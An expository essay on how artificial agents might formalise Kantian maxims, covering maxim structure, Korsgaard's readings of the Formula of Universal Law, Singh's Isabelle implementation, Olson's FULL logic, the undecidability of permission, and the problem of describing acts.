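# How artificial agents could formalise moral maxims and their circumstances

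## What a maxim contains and what it takes to formalise one

A maxim is the principle an agent acts on, of the form "in these circumstances, do this act for this purpose". The term comes from the moral philosophy of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who held that moral judgement applies first to maxims and only through them to behaviour. Two shopkeepers may charge a child the same fair price, one to protect the shop's reputation and the other because overcharging would be wrong. On Kant's view, they act on different maxims and deserve different assessments. Kant's best-known test for maxims, the Formula of Universal Law, is roughly whether an agent could act on a maxim in a world where everyone else acted on it too.

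Kant's test mentions no particular duty, which has made it attractive in machine ethics, the field that tries to build artificial agents able to reason about right and wrong. A program given a rule such as "do not harm" would forbid surgery unless a human had foreseen the exception. To apply Kant's test, a program would in principle need only a maxim and some non-moral knowledge of how the world works. Olson (2026) makes this case in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* and sets out a logic for it. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, built a version of the test in a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs and checks them. Both start from maxims that a human has already written. Someone looked at a situation, decided what the agent was doing and why, and then formalised the answer, which means putting it into a language a program can reason with. How much of this work an artificial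 agent could take over depends on what a maxim contains, which philosophers disagree about.

### Act, purpose and circumstances

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant contrasts a maxim, the principle on which a person does act, with a practical law, the principle on which every rational being ought to act. In his most discussed example, a man needs money and knows that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay, but he also knows he never can. His maxim is roughly "if I believe I am short of money, I will borrow and promise to repay, though I know I never will." Kant states a circumstance (believing oneself in need) and an act (borrowing on a false promise), but the reader has to fill in the purpose, which is to get the money and so get out of trouble.

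The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives a fuller pattern: "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E". The letter A stands for a type of act, C for a type of circumstance and E for a type of end. An act type is a kind of act, such as lying or joking, that includes many particular pieces of behaviour. The man in the example speaks particular words to a particular lender on a particular day, but his maxim mentions only a false promise. The end, or purpose, is the state of affairs the agent acts to bring about. The circumstances are the facts of the situation that the maxim names as conditions for acting. Most facts about any situation, such as the weather or the lender's age, never enter the maxim.

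There are good reasons to include the agent's purpose in a maxim. Mandle (2023), in *Maxims*, points to the shopkeepers, whose outward conduct is indistinguishable, and to Kant's remark that "every maxim of action contains an end". Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, reaches the same conclusion from Paul Dietrichson's example of a mother who resolves to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds at birth. Korsgaard objects that this is not yet a proper maxim, because a low birth weight is not recognisable as a reason for killing anyone. The test is whether an agent's reasons are sufficient, so the maxim has to contain them.

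Mandle would add another component, the incentive, which is whatever the agent finds good about the act or the end. A shopkeeper who charges a fair price for its own sake has no separate end, and only the incentive shows whether he does it from liking or from duty. Neither Olson nor Singh includes this component.

Other writers include fewer parts in a maxim. Scharding (2016), in *Crafting Maxims*, uses the form "In condition C, I do action A", which has no place for a purpose. The philosopher Onora O'Neill is cited for two different forms. Singh credits her with the three-part maxim of circumstance, act and goal, while *On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests* illustrates her view with "I will A if B". In the introduction to the second edition of *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill doubts that she would now treat the structure of maxims in "quite so austere and formal" a way,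 though she still sees the advantages. *Recent work on Kantian maxims II* (2010) is part of a two-part survey that covers eight different accounts of what maxims are, so a programmer will not find a standard definition to use.

### Whether circumstances belong

The disagreement that matters most for formalisation is whether a maxim should include circumstances. Singh follows O'Neill and writes a maxim as a triple: in circumstances C, do act A for goal G. Olson deliberately leaves out the circumstances and writes a maxim as a pair, an act done for a purpose. Olson accepts that context matters in moral reasoning but worries about tailoring, which means adding circumstances to a maxim until it passes the test. Singh admits that the triple carries this risk, since a maxim of lying for easy money "when my name is John Doe" would pass.

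Whether a maxim names circumstances determines who acts in the universalised world, the imagined world in which everyone to whom the maxim applies acts on it. If it does, the law covers everyone in those circumstances, but if it names only an act and a purpose, the law covers everyone who has that purpose. In Olson's version of the false promise, an agent called Karli makes a false promise to her friend Jan to get money for travel. The resulting law covers everyone who wants travel money, whether or not they are in need, though the difference matters little in this example.

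The choice of circumstance can affect whether a maxim passes Kant's test. Singh mentions a maxim whose circumstance is "when I am a man", whose act is marrying a man and whose purpose is to share a life with him. Critics think it fails the test, since sexual reproduction would stop if all men acted on it. Kantians reply that the critics have picked the wrong circumstance. They keep the act and purpose but replace the circumstance with "when I love a man", and argue that everyone could act on that maxim.

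A two-part maxim can draw this distinction only by including the circumstance in the description of the act (marrying a man one loves) or of the purpose. Olson's treatment of surgery seems to do this. It compares a murderer who uses a knife with a surgeon who cuts into a *willing* patient, and the patient's consent is a circumstance by any ordinary standard. So leaving circumstances out of the official form may do more to hide the problem of choosing them than to solve it.

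### The Formula of Universal Law and three kinds of contradiction

The Formula of Universal Law is Kant's rule to act only on maxims that one can also will as universal laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following O'Neill and John Rawls, sets it out as a four-step procedure. First, the agent states the maxim. Second, the agent recasts it as a law of nature under which everyone acts that way. Third, the agent asks whether the maxim is conceivable in a world with that law, and fourth, whether one could rationally will to act on it there. If the maxim fails at the third step, the agent has a perfect duty not to act on it, which allows no exceptions for convenience. If it fails only at the fourth, the duty is imperfect, and the agent has some choice about when and how much to do. Never helping anyone is Kant's example of a maxim that fails at the fourth step, because a world without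 help is conceivable but nobody who may need help can rationally will it.

An agent asking whether it "can will" a maxim is looking for a contradiction. Olson stresses that it is not consulting its preferences about how others behave, as it would under the Golden Rule. Kant's texts leave open what sort of contradiction is meant, and Korsgaard distinguishes three readings, all of which condemn the false promise but for different reasons.

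On the logical reading, the universalised world is inconceivable. If everyone in need made false promises to repay, lenders would stop accepting them and the practice would die out. The man would then be imagining a world in which he makes such a promise and no such promises exist. This reading works for acts that depend on a convention, but it fails for what Korsgaard calls natural acts, such as killing, which remain possible however many people commit them. A world in which exhausted mothers kill babies that cry at night is horrible but conceivable.

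The teleological reading looks for a conflict with a natural purpose or with a harmony of human purposes. One might say, for example, that promising exists to create trust, which it would do poorly if everyone made false promises. Korsgaard objects that the agent may not care about that purpose. Unless something commits the false promiser to a world with trust in it, he can accept that promising would no longer serve its function.

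Korsgaard favours the practical reading, on which a maxim is contradictory if the act would no longer achieve its purpose in the universalised world. This ties the contradiction to a purpose the agent certainly has, since it is part of the maxim. Promises secure loans only because lenders believe them, and lenders believe them only if promises are normally true. In a world where everyone in need promises falsely, a false promise no longer brings in any money. The man wills to get money by this means, but in willing the universal law he also wills a world in which the means is useless. The reading also answers Hegel's old objection that a world without deposits or promises is not contradictory. The world need not be contradictory, because the contradiction lies in an agent who plans to use a practice and also wills its disappearance.

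The practical contradiction test also handles some natural acts, but the result then depends on how the purpose is worded. Suppose a job candidate considers murdering a rival. Universal murder does not frustrate the purpose of having the rival dead, but it does frustrate the purpose of getting the job and keeping it securely, because the next ambitious candidate will murder the new employee. Korsgaard concedes that killing for revenge, or suicide to escape misery, yields no practical contradiction, because the agent wants an immediate result and gets it.

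Other scholars reject the reading. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, finds it less faithful to Kant's text than the logical reading. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, thinks standard summaries of the test neglect the words "at the same time" in Kant's formula.

Olson and Singh both adopt the practical reading, which has a clear appeal for computer scientists. Whether an act still brings about its purpose when everyone does it is a question about causes. An agent might answer it from a world model, its internal representation of how its situation works and what its acts would cause, without needing a theory of natural purposes. However, the answer then depends on getting the purpose right.

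### "All", "some" and "must not"

Putting any of this into logic requires exact counterparts for "everyone" and "wrong". Quantifiers, which specify how many things a statement covers, provide the counterpart for "everyone". Standard logic has two, "all" (∀) and "some" (∃), where "some" means at least one. Karli's maxim is about Karli and Jan. Olson's universal law replaces Karli with "all" and Jan with "some", so *all* agents who want money for travel make a false promise to *some* agent. A law under which everyone makes false promises to Jan would describe a very different world, probably one in which only Jan stops lending.

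Olson points out that the standard quantifiers, "all" and "some", cannot express "few" or "most". This matters for the false promise, which depends on promises being *normally* true. Without a way to express "most", Olson's proof relies on the premise that people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes a false one. Read literally, this means that Karli's single lie would destroy all trust in such promises, even if nobody else lied.

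Deontic operators mark something as obligatory, permissible or impermissible, and logics that contain them are called deontic logics. The three operators can be defined in terms of one another. An act is impermissible if it is not permissible, and obligatory if leaving it undone is impermissible. Many systems attach the operators to acts alone. Singh uses a logic in which an obligation holds relative to a context ("A is obligated in the context B"). Olson attaches the operators to an act together with its purpose, so the same knife cut can be impermissible as murder and permissible as surgery.

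If a maxim fails a universalizability test, acting on it is impermissible, but if it passes, acting on it could be either optional or obligatory. *On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests* reports O'Neill's solution, which is to test each maxim alongside its contrary, a maxim that could not be a universal law together with it. If the maxim passes and its contrary fails, the maxim is obligatory; if both pass, each is merely permissible.

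A maxim has many contraries, and whether it is permissible or obligatory can depend on which one it is compared with. Becoming a doctor and not an engineer is merely permissible when compared with becoming an engineer and not a doctor, but obligatory when compared with becoming a serial criminal and neither a doctor nor an engineer. Olson's definition pairs each act only with its omission, but the problem remains because the same act can fall under several maxims. An agent deciding whether to help a friend move house may be acting on a maxim about helping friends or on one about helping friends move, and each has its own omission. An artificial agent that wrote its own maxims would therefore have different obligations depending on which alternatives it happened to formulate.

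### From a situation to a verdict

Five steps lead from a situation to a verdict: name the act, find the purpose, choose the circumstances, quantify, and test. In an invented example, a supplier receives 100 orders a day, 10 of them from hospitals. It ships hospital orders first, and all 100 buyers want that priority. The supplier takes buyers at their word as long as at least half of the hospital claims it receives are true. A purchasing agent, a program that buys supplies for a company, falsely tells the supplier that its order is for a hospital to get priority.

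On an ordinary day the lie works. The supplier receives 11 hospital claims, 10 of them true, and honours them all. In the universalised world, all 90 buyers who are not ordering for a hospital make the same claim. The supplier then receives 100 claims, of which only 10 are true, far below half, and stops honouring them. The agent's claim no longer gets it priority, which is a practical contradiction. This would be so even if the supplier went on believing everybody, since 100 orders cannot all go first. The logical reading gives a less certain result, because buyers could still send the words "for a hospital" even though the practice that made them worth sending would be gone.

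| Step | In the hospital case | Who normally does it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the act | Falsely claiming that an order is for a hospital | A human |
| Find the purpose | Getting priority | A human |
| Choose the circumstances | The order is not for a hospital, and the supplier ships hospital orders first | A human, or nobody if the logic leaves them out |
| Quantify | Every buyer in these circumstances who wants priority makes the false claim | A definition that a human has built into the logic |
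| Test | 10 true claims out of 100, so the claim no longer brings priority | A theorem prover for Singh; proofs on paper for Olson |

Humans do more of the work than the table suggests, since they also supply the non-moral background facts that the test needs, in this case the number of orders, the number of hospitals and the supplier's threshold of one half. Olson says that the logic takes the process of formulating maxims as given. Singh describes translating real situations into maxims as an open problem, and imagines an "input parser" that would do it. Mandle observes that Kant, too, simply stipulates the maxims in his examples. Yet Kant also held that nobody can observe a maxim directly, not even their own.

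In 1958 Elizabeth Anscombe complained that Kant's rule is "useless without stipulations" about which descriptions of an act are relevant to its maxim. A lie can also be described as an utterance, a favour to one's employer or a movement of air. In Olson's computational version of the problem, a murder is accurately described as destroying a collection of cells, and its maxim may then pass. The purchasing agent's log might record only that it sent a message containing the word "hospital" and that its order left the warehouse early. Everyone could send such messages without contradiction, and the log would not record that the agent's purpose was to get the early shipment.

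## Systems that test maxims written by humans

Every formal version of Kant's test starts with a maxim that somebody has already written. The versions differ in their logic and in how much else a human must supply, which is often more than it first appears.

### Early proposals

In 1976 the philosopher Moshe Kroy published a partial formalisation of the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, of which the Formula of Universal Law is one version. Kroy used a logic of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Singh, who later put Kroy's version into a theorem prover, says its core idea is that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. Olson thinks it is closer to the Golden Rule, "Don't do to others what you don't want done to yourself." On either reading, a human supplies the formula with an act but no purpose, so it would treat the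 two shopkeepers alike. The formula also forbids very little, since people have equal permission to lie whether everyone may do so or nobody may.

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011, first published in 2006), Thomas Powers asks what computational structures a Kantian machine would need. He argues that a rule-based ethical theory suits a computer because rules are computationally tractable. He considers three views of how the categorical imperative works: as a test of consistency, as commonsense practical reasoning and as a test of coherence.

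On the consistency view, the machine takes a maxim and some facts and deduces whether the act is forbidden, permissible or obligatory. A year before the article first appeared, Powers (2005) had already noted in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that this test may be "vacuous", because it may forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. The maxim "make a false promise to get money" produces a contradiction only when somebody adds that lenders lend on trust and that trust has limits. Powers suggested supplementing the test with subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules, but a human has to write those as well.

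The commonsense view uses non-monotonic logic, in which a program can withdraw a conclusion when it receives new information. For example, it might conclude that a bird flies, then withdraw this when told that the bird is a penguin. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) explain in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that such a logic could represent conditions that defeat a maxim. A human would supply the general rules and their exceptions.

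On the coherence view, the machine compares a new maxim with the maxims it already holds. This resembles belief revision, the study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information conflicts with them. The machine needs a starting set of maxims, and if these were coherent but bad, it would presumably accept more bad ones. Dyoub and colleagues find it unclear how the machine would carry out the update. They also report that Powers's three views remained abstract and that none had been implemented.

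### Singh's definitions

Singh's system runs in the theorem prover Isabelle. Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues had already written an Isabelle library for dyadic deontic logic, in which obligations depend on a context. Singh added 100 lines of code, including the Formula of Universal Law as an axiom, a statement the prover accepts without proof. Diekmann (2023) later used Isabelle to model a more personal reading of the categorical imperative in *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*.

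A human describes the maxim as a triple (C, A, G) of circumstances, act and goal. C and G are sentences that are true or false at each possible world. A is a sentence with a gap for a person, such as "... falsely promises to repay a loan", and A(s) is the sentence with person s in the gap. The test then rests on three definitions and the axiom:

- A person s *wills* the maxim if C → A(s), so that s does the act whenever the circumstances hold.
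- The maxim is *effective* for s if s wills it exactly when G is true.
- The maxim is *not universalisable* if, whenever everyone wills it, it is not effective for s.
- The axiom prohibits s from acting on any well-formed maxim that is not universalisable.

A maxim is "well-formed" if its circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. Singh's example of a badly formed one is "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." Kant scholars do not discuss this condition. Singh added it after discovering that the axiom is inconsistent if it also covers badly formed maxims. Singh also sees a philosophical lesson in this, since a principle of doing X when one is already doing X cannot guide anyone.

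The definitions are looser than the English words they stand for. The goal plays no part in willing, so both shopkeepers will the maxim "charge a fair price to protect my reputation", whatever their actual reasons. A maxim is effective if its goal is met when the agent wills it and at no other time. Someone who carried an umbrella only on rainy days, and on all of them, could therefore have an effective maxim of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Only the act can be applied to different people, so the circumstances stay tied to the original agent. If C is "I am short of money", then in the universalised world everyone makes false promises whenever *I* am short of money.

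Singh checked the axiom with Nitpick, a program that looks for small models in which a statement is false. Nitpick found such a model for the Formula of Universal Law in the original logic, so the axiom does not already follow from that logic. Nitpick also found a model that satisfies the logic and the axiom together, so the two are consistent.

### Lies, jokes and a murderer at the door

In the first worked case, a human gives Isabelle a well-formed maxim and states that it is a lie. By Singh's definition, the act therefore requires knowingly uttering a falsehood, and the goal requires somebody to believe it. The human also supplies a "convention of trust", under which nobody believes a given falsehood if everyone utters it. A further assumption limits the argument to worlds where the circumstances hold. The intended argument is that if everyone wills the maxim, everyone utters the falsehood,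 so nobody believes it and the goal fails. The maxim is therefore ineffective when universal, and the axiom prohibits it.

Jokes test whether the system can draw finer distinctions. Many critics have objected that Kant's ban on lying would also ban saying something false in fun. Korsgaard replies that a joke is meant to amuse and does not depend on deception. Singh therefore defines a joke as the same act as a lie, but with a goal that does not require anybody to believe the falsehood. The definition leaves out humour. Isabelle then proves that joking is permissible, given the same convention of trust. The two cases differ only in the goal, and a human has told the program which kind of goal each one has.

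The third case is the most famous in the literature on Kant and lying. Bill, a murderer, knocks on the door and asks whether Sara is at home. She is, and the agent considers saying that she is out. Critics say that Kant's test forbids this lie, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing people's answers and search the house.

Korsgaard answers that a murderer who wants information has to hide his intentions. Bill, the murderer, supposes that the person at the door does not know who he is, so he does not expect a lie. The lie therefore works even in a world where everyone lies to murderers. This defence covers only lies to someone who is himself deceiving. If a murderer announces his plan, Korsgaard thinks the right response is to refuse to answer.

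Singh formalises the argument with three assumptions besides the maxims of the agent and the murderer. The first is that protecting Sara requires Bill to believe that she is out. The second is that someone who thinks another person is lying does not believe the statement. The third, which Singh calls the heaviest, is that if a maxim is universal, people expect anyone they believe to be in its circumstances to act on it. Isabelle proves that the lie is permissible, but according to a comment in the code, the proof does not use the common-sense assumptions, which are too weak to generate a prohibition.

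That comment explains less than it seems to. Failing to derive a prohibition does not prove a permission, so the proof needs another basis for it. The proof cites only two assumptions, neither of which concerns Bill's beliefs: that the murderer's maxim is well-formed and that the murderer is at the door in every world.

The lying proof has a similar gap. It cites the form of the maxim, its well-formedness and the assumption that the circumstances hold, but not the definition of a lie or the convention of trust, which are the two premises that the argument in words depends on.

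### What the well-formedness condition demands

A likely explanation lies in how Singh's paper writes the well-formedness condition. It requires the following at every world:

¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))

The paper lists → among the operators of propositional logic, where it normally stands for the material conditional. A material conditional "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so ¬(C → G) means that the circumstances hold and the goal does not, and ¬(C → A(s)) means that the circumstances hold and s does not do the act. This makes sense as a description of one moment, when someone needs money but has not yet made the promise or got the money. But the condition has to hold at *every* world, so the circumstances are true everywhere, the goal is true nowhere, and the agent never does the act.

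If C is always true and A(s) is always false, then C → A(s) is always false, so s never wills the maxim. There is then no world in which everyone wills it. A maxim counts as not universalisable if it is ineffective whenever everyone wills it, and this condition is automatically true if everyone never wills it. Therefore, no well-formed maxim is universalisable, and the axiom prohibits all of them, whether or not they involve lying.

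This would explain why the lying proof needs no facts about lying. It derives "not universalisable" from the maxim's form and well-formedness alone, as the material reading predicts. If the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim and nothing can be both prohibited and permissible, then no well-formed maxim can satisfy the assumptions used in the two permissible cases, joking and lying to the murderer. Isabelle would then be deriving permission from contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows.

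Nitpick's model in which the Formula of Universal Law fails also has a true circumstance, a false act and a false goal. This is weaker evidence because the model has only one world, so "at every world" and "at some world" mean the same thing.

The defect is in the definitions and proofs as the paper prints them. The whole system may not have it, since the fuller code behind Singh's Harvard thesis may state the condition differently. A natural repair is to require only that *some* world has the circumstances without the goal, and similarly for the act, which is enough to express the idea that the circumstances do not contain the goal. The argument about lying would then need the convention of trust and would succeed with it, since universal lying would make the goal false while everyone was willing the maxim. But the repaired axiom would cover many more maxims, and Isabelle would have to check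 again that it is consistent.

### Eight tests of faithfulness to Kant

Singh also wrote eight tests for properties that a version of Kant's rule should have, and applied them to the original deontic logic, Kroy's formula and the new system. The original logic passes none. Kroy's formula passes two, because it adds something to the original logic and makes an obligation for one person an obligation for everyone. The new system passes all eight.

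Two of the tests that Kroy's formula fails concern obligation in general. Obligations must never contradict each other, and being obliged to do both A and B must amount to being obliged to do each. Isabelle proves that any system with the second property avoids contradictory obligations, so the two tests are not independent. Three others check whether the system can prohibit acts that are impossible to universalise, conventional acts such as false promising, and natural acts such as murder. The remaining test requires a robust representation of maxims, which Kroy's formula and the original logic lack because they evaluate acts.

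The perfect score is not very strong evidence. Singh ran the tests while writing the formalisation, much as programmers write code to pass existing tests. More importantly, none of the eight tests checks whether a harmless maxim comes out permissible. A system that prohibited every well-formed maxim could do well on the tests about prohibition, so most of the evidence that the system can also permit maxims has to come from the joking proof.

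### FULL: operators for willing, causing and acting for a purpose

In April 2026 Olson published a different approach, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, or FULL. Its proofs are on paper, but purposes and causes have operators of their own. Does(a, b) means that agent a does act b. Causes(x, p) means that doing or omitting an act, x, brings about the state of affairs p. Wills(a, p) means that a is committed to making p true. For(x, p) means that someone does or omits x in order to achieve p, and this is the form of a maxim. Six rules of inference connect the operators:

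| Rule | If ... | then ... |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | an act causes a state of affairs | that state of affairs holds whenever the agent does the act |
| R2 | an agent wills something | the agent does not will its opposite |
| R3 | one statement implies another | an agent who wills the first also wills the second |
| R4 | an agent wills anything at all | whatever willing requires is true, such as that the agent is alive |
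| R5 | an agent does an act for a purpose | the agent does the act and wills the purpose |
| R6 | an agent does an act for a purpose | the act causes the purpose |

R5 ties willing to a purpose, so the shopkeepers now have different maxims. R6 comes from Kant's idea that a rational agent who wills an end also wills the means to it. In Olson's explanation, the agent must *take* the act to be a cause of the purpose, but the conclusion of the formal rule is that the act *is* a cause. Together with R1 and R5, R6 implies that anyone who acts for a purpose achieves it. A student who revises to pass an exam and fails would not have been revising for that purpose. This does little harm in an idealised test of one's own maxim, but it would describe real agents poorly.

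To test its maxim, the agent wills that the maxim be a universal law, wills to act on it in a world where that law holds, and checks whether a contradiction follows. If one does, acting on the maxim is impermissible.

### The false promise, step by step

Karli's maxim is to make a false promise to Jan in order to have money for travel. Olson supplies three background facts:

- B1: another agent also wills to have travel money.
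- B2: a promise to repay brings someone travel money only if the person who receives the promise believes it.
- B3: people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

B3 is much stronger than ordinary experience supports, but it makes the proof simple. A separate procedure turns the maxim into the universal law "all agents who will to have travel money make a false promise to some agent". The proof then runs as follows:

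1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1, someone else wants travel money, so under the law that person makes a false promise. By R3, Karli wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
2. By B3, nobody in such a world believes promises to repay. By R3, Karli wills this too.
3. By B2, promises that nobody believes do not bring anyone travel money. By R3, Karli wills that promising is not a means to travel money.
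4. A false promise is a kind of promise, so Karli wills that her own false promise to Jan does not cause her to have travel money. By R2, she does *not* will that it does cause this.
5. Karli also wills to act on her maxim. By R6, acting on it implies that her false promise causes her to have travel money. By R3, she *does* will that it causes this.

The last two steps contradict each other, so acting on the maxim is impermissible. The proof does not assume that lying is wrong, but it does rely on the maxim, the three facts and a human's declaration that false promises are a kind of promise.

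Nearly every step of the proof uses R3. The usual version of this rule covers only implications that the logic can prove by itself, but Olson also applies it to facts about the world, such as B2 and B3. This causes a problem once we add the fact that Karli does not have the money yet. In classical logic a false statement implies anything, so "Karli has travel money" now implies "Karli does not have travel money". By R3, if she wills to have the money, she also wills not to have it, which R2 rules out.

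That contradiction does not depend on promises, so it would also arise if Karli planned to earn the money by working, and the test would classify her plan as impermissible. Olson's three proofs avoid the problem because their background facts do not specify whether the agent has already achieved the purpose. A stricter version of R3, perhaps one limited to general causal laws, might also avoid it. Under the printed rules, though, a human has to decide which facts to give the agent and which true facts to withhold.

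### Murder, refusing to help and two kinds of contradiction

The murder case reuses Korsgaard's example of a job candidate who murders a rival, with Karli as the murderer and Jan as the rival. Olson supplies the facts that murdering a rival secures the job only if nobody murders the murderer, and that someone else wants to get the job instead of Karli. The rest of the proof resembles the one about the false promise. Olson defends the second fact by noting that Karli can never be certain she has no competitors, and that Jan is presumably one. An agent that formed its own maxims would have to identify such competitors itself.

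The third maxim is never to help anyone, in order to have more leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can stay alive without some help from others, for example in infancy or illness. If everyone who wants leisure refuses to help, nobody helps Karli, so she is not alive. But by R4 she must be alive to will anything, including this maxim.

Unlike Singh's system, FULL uses the difference between these cases to sort duties. In the false promise and the murder, the agent wills both that the act causes its purpose and that it does not. Kantians call this a contradiction in conception, and it yields a perfect duty. In refusing to help, the agent wills something that conflicts with what willing itself requires. This is a contradiction in the will, and it yields an imperfect duty. The classification of murder is disputed, and Olson notes that the philosopher Barbara Herman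 treats it as a contradiction in the will.

The last proof yields a rather odd positive duty. Since Karli may not refuse all help to others for the sake of leisure, it follows in FULL that she must help somebody *for the sake of leisure*. By R6, she can act on that only if helping people causes her to have leisure time. Kant's duty was to care about other people's needs, and switching between an act and its omission does not supply that purpose.

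### Why permission is hard to compute

Olson defines a permissible maxim as one from which no contradiction follows. FULL therefore needs to find only one contradiction to show that a maxim is impermissible, but must rule out all contradictions to show that a maxim is permissible. A contradiction follows from a maxim if there is a finite proof of it. A program can go through all possible proofs in order of length, and will eventually reach one that ends in a contradiction if such a proof exists. If none exists, the search may go on for ever, and the program may be unable to determine whether the next proof will end in a contradiction.

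Better search methods cannot remove this problem in general. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it has a proof. FULL contains all of first-order logic, so no program can decide for every maxim and every set of background facts whether a contradiction follows.

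Suppose a maxim's background facts describe a computer program step by step and add that an act will achieve its purpose only if the program never stops. If the program stops, there is a finite proof that it does, and so a proof that the act fails. If it runs for ever, no such proof exists and the maxim may well be permissible. A general method for telling these cases apart would solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Turing proved that no program can solve it for every case.

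Olson adds a default rule that a maxim is impermissible if nobody can prove it permissible. This does not help an agent with a deadline, because establishing that no such proof exists can be just as hard. In practice the agent would need to limit how long it searches. If it treats a maxim as permissible when time runs out, it may act on one that a slightly longer search would have shown to be contradictory. If it treats the maxim as impermissible, it may refuse to perform surgery because it cannot complete an endless search. Olson's argument that surgery is permissible is informal, and all three of the formal proofs about maxims show that something is impermissible.

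Many practical cases are easier. With a fixed list of 100 buyers, a claim about "all buyers" is a series of statements joined by "and", and a claim about "some buyer" is a series joined by "or", so a program can in principle check every combination of facts about the buyers. A model finder such as Nitpick can also show that a set of statements is consistent by producing a small world in which they are all true. That would justify calling a maxim permissible, provided the model finder handled both FULL's operators and ordinary logic.

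Defining permission as the absence of a contradiction also means that an agent with fewer background facts permits more maxims, and faster computers would not change this. If a human forgets to include B3, nothing connects false promises with a loss of trust, so the contradiction disappears and Karli's false promise becomes permissible. Adding B3 later withdraws the permission, which is the non-monotonic behaviour that Powers associated with commonsense reasoning. An agent with no background facts would forbid only maxims that contradict themselves, as Powers feared in 2005.

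### The missing input parser

Both recent systems rely on someone else to write the maxims. Olson calls this a "sincere limitation", because the logic also has to assume that the act is properly described. The example is Oedipus, the king in Greek tragedy who killed a man without knowing it was his father. "Killing a stranger" and "killing one's father" both describe what he did, and a test might treat them differently. Olson reports that philosophers think choosing the right description probably still takes moral intuition. If so, FULL reduces the moral judgement that humans have to build into a machine but may not remove it.

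Singh also acknowledges that the system is not ready for use. Singh argues for automating Kant partly because his test examines the structure of an act without adding up its consequences, so an act affecting a million people is as easy to represent as one affecting a single person. This simplifies the task for what Singh calls a "person crafting an input", who still has to write the maxim, define terms such as lying, and supply facts about how people would respond if everyone acted on the maxim.

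Singh proposes putting the test inside a larger "ethics engine". An input parser would write the maxim, the existing system would judge it, and an output parser would turn the judgement into an instruction. Neither parser exists yet. Singh suggests that the input parser might use heuristics for "moral closeness" to pick out the relevant circumstances, or that maxims might be learned through machine learning.

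The paper's example is an AI-operated drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital, where shrapnel could well hurt civilians. Singh's parser would produce a maxim with war as the circumstance, bombing a factory beside a hospital as the act, and a quick end to the war as the purpose. The drone's sensors might register two buildings, a target and a probable blast radius. To turn this data into the maxim, the parser would have to identify the planned act as bombing and its purpose as ending the war, and determine that the hospital is morally relevant. If it wrote only "bomb a factory", the hospital would not affect the verdict.

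## Classifying what happens as a type of act

An agent that wrote its own maxims would first have to classify the act. Its logs and sensors record events, such as a message leaving a server at 9:02 or a blade entering a body. Kant's test applies to types of act, such as lying or killing, because the background facts describe what happens when everyone does things of that type. To classify an event, the agent needs knowledge of causes, conventions and beliefs. It also has to choose which type to use, because even a perfect classifier would return many types for the same event.

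### One event, many descriptions

Anscombe (1958) argued in *Modern Moral Philosophy* that Kant never considered that a lie might be relevantly described as anything but a lie. She made the same complaint about John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism, since almost any action that falls under one principle of utility can be redescribed to fall under several. Replacing Kant's test with another general principle would therefore not remove the difficulty. *Rething Metaethics with G.E.M. Anscombe* (2025) describes the result as an antinomy, in which an action is good under one description and evil under another.

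Under the rules of FULL, this could happen in Olson's example of a murder described as destroying a collection of cells. If Karli's maxim describes what she does to her rival Jan as murder, it fails as before. If it describes the act as destroying a collection of cells, then every candidate in the universalised world destroys *some* collection of cells. Anyone does that by scratching an itch, so nobody has to die and the contradiction disappears.

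Telling the program that these particular cells are Jan would not be enough, because Olson's procedure works on the symbols in the maxim and replaces the particular cells with "some collection of cells" before any fact about Jan can affect the result.

Some true descriptions of an act can be ruled out because the agent does not know them. Oedipus, for example, cannot have acted on a maxim of killing his father. Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an act is intentional only under some of its descriptions. Considering what the agent knows does not help with Karli, who presumably knows that Jan is made of cells.

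### How one act generates another

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), put such descriptions in order. People often do one thing *by* doing another, and Goldman called this relation level-generation. It comes in four kinds:

- **Causal:** someone turns on a light by flipping a switch, because flipping the switch causes the light to come on.
- **Conventional:** a driver signals a turn by putting an arm out of the window, because a rule of the road gives the gesture that meaning.
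- **Simple:** a girl outjumps her brother by jumping six feet, because he jumped only five.
- **Augmentation:** someone who runs also runs quickly, which is the same act with its manner added.

When someone kills a victim by pulling a trigger, Goldman counted the pulling and the killing as different acts. Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that there is one act with several descriptions. One of Goldman's arguments is that pulling the trigger causes the gun to fire, but it would be odd to say that killing the victim does. If the pulling and the killing have different effects, they cannot be the same act.

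A programmer can follow either view, by storing several linked acts or one event with several labels. Either way, the maxim has to mention one of those acts or labels. Goldman's links between acts are more useful than his way of counting them, because each kind of link requires different knowledge. An agent needs a causal model to infer that flipping the switch turns on the light. To recognise that an extended arm signals a turn, it needs to know the convention, which no causal model would supply.

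### Type hierarchies

An ontology arranges the available act types in a hierarchy. Whatever is true of a type is also true of the types below it, so a fact about all promises applies to false promises. Olson's proof about the false promise uses this inference, but the function that names Karli's act returns something already labelled as a FalsePromise, and no rule derives that label from what she said to Jan.

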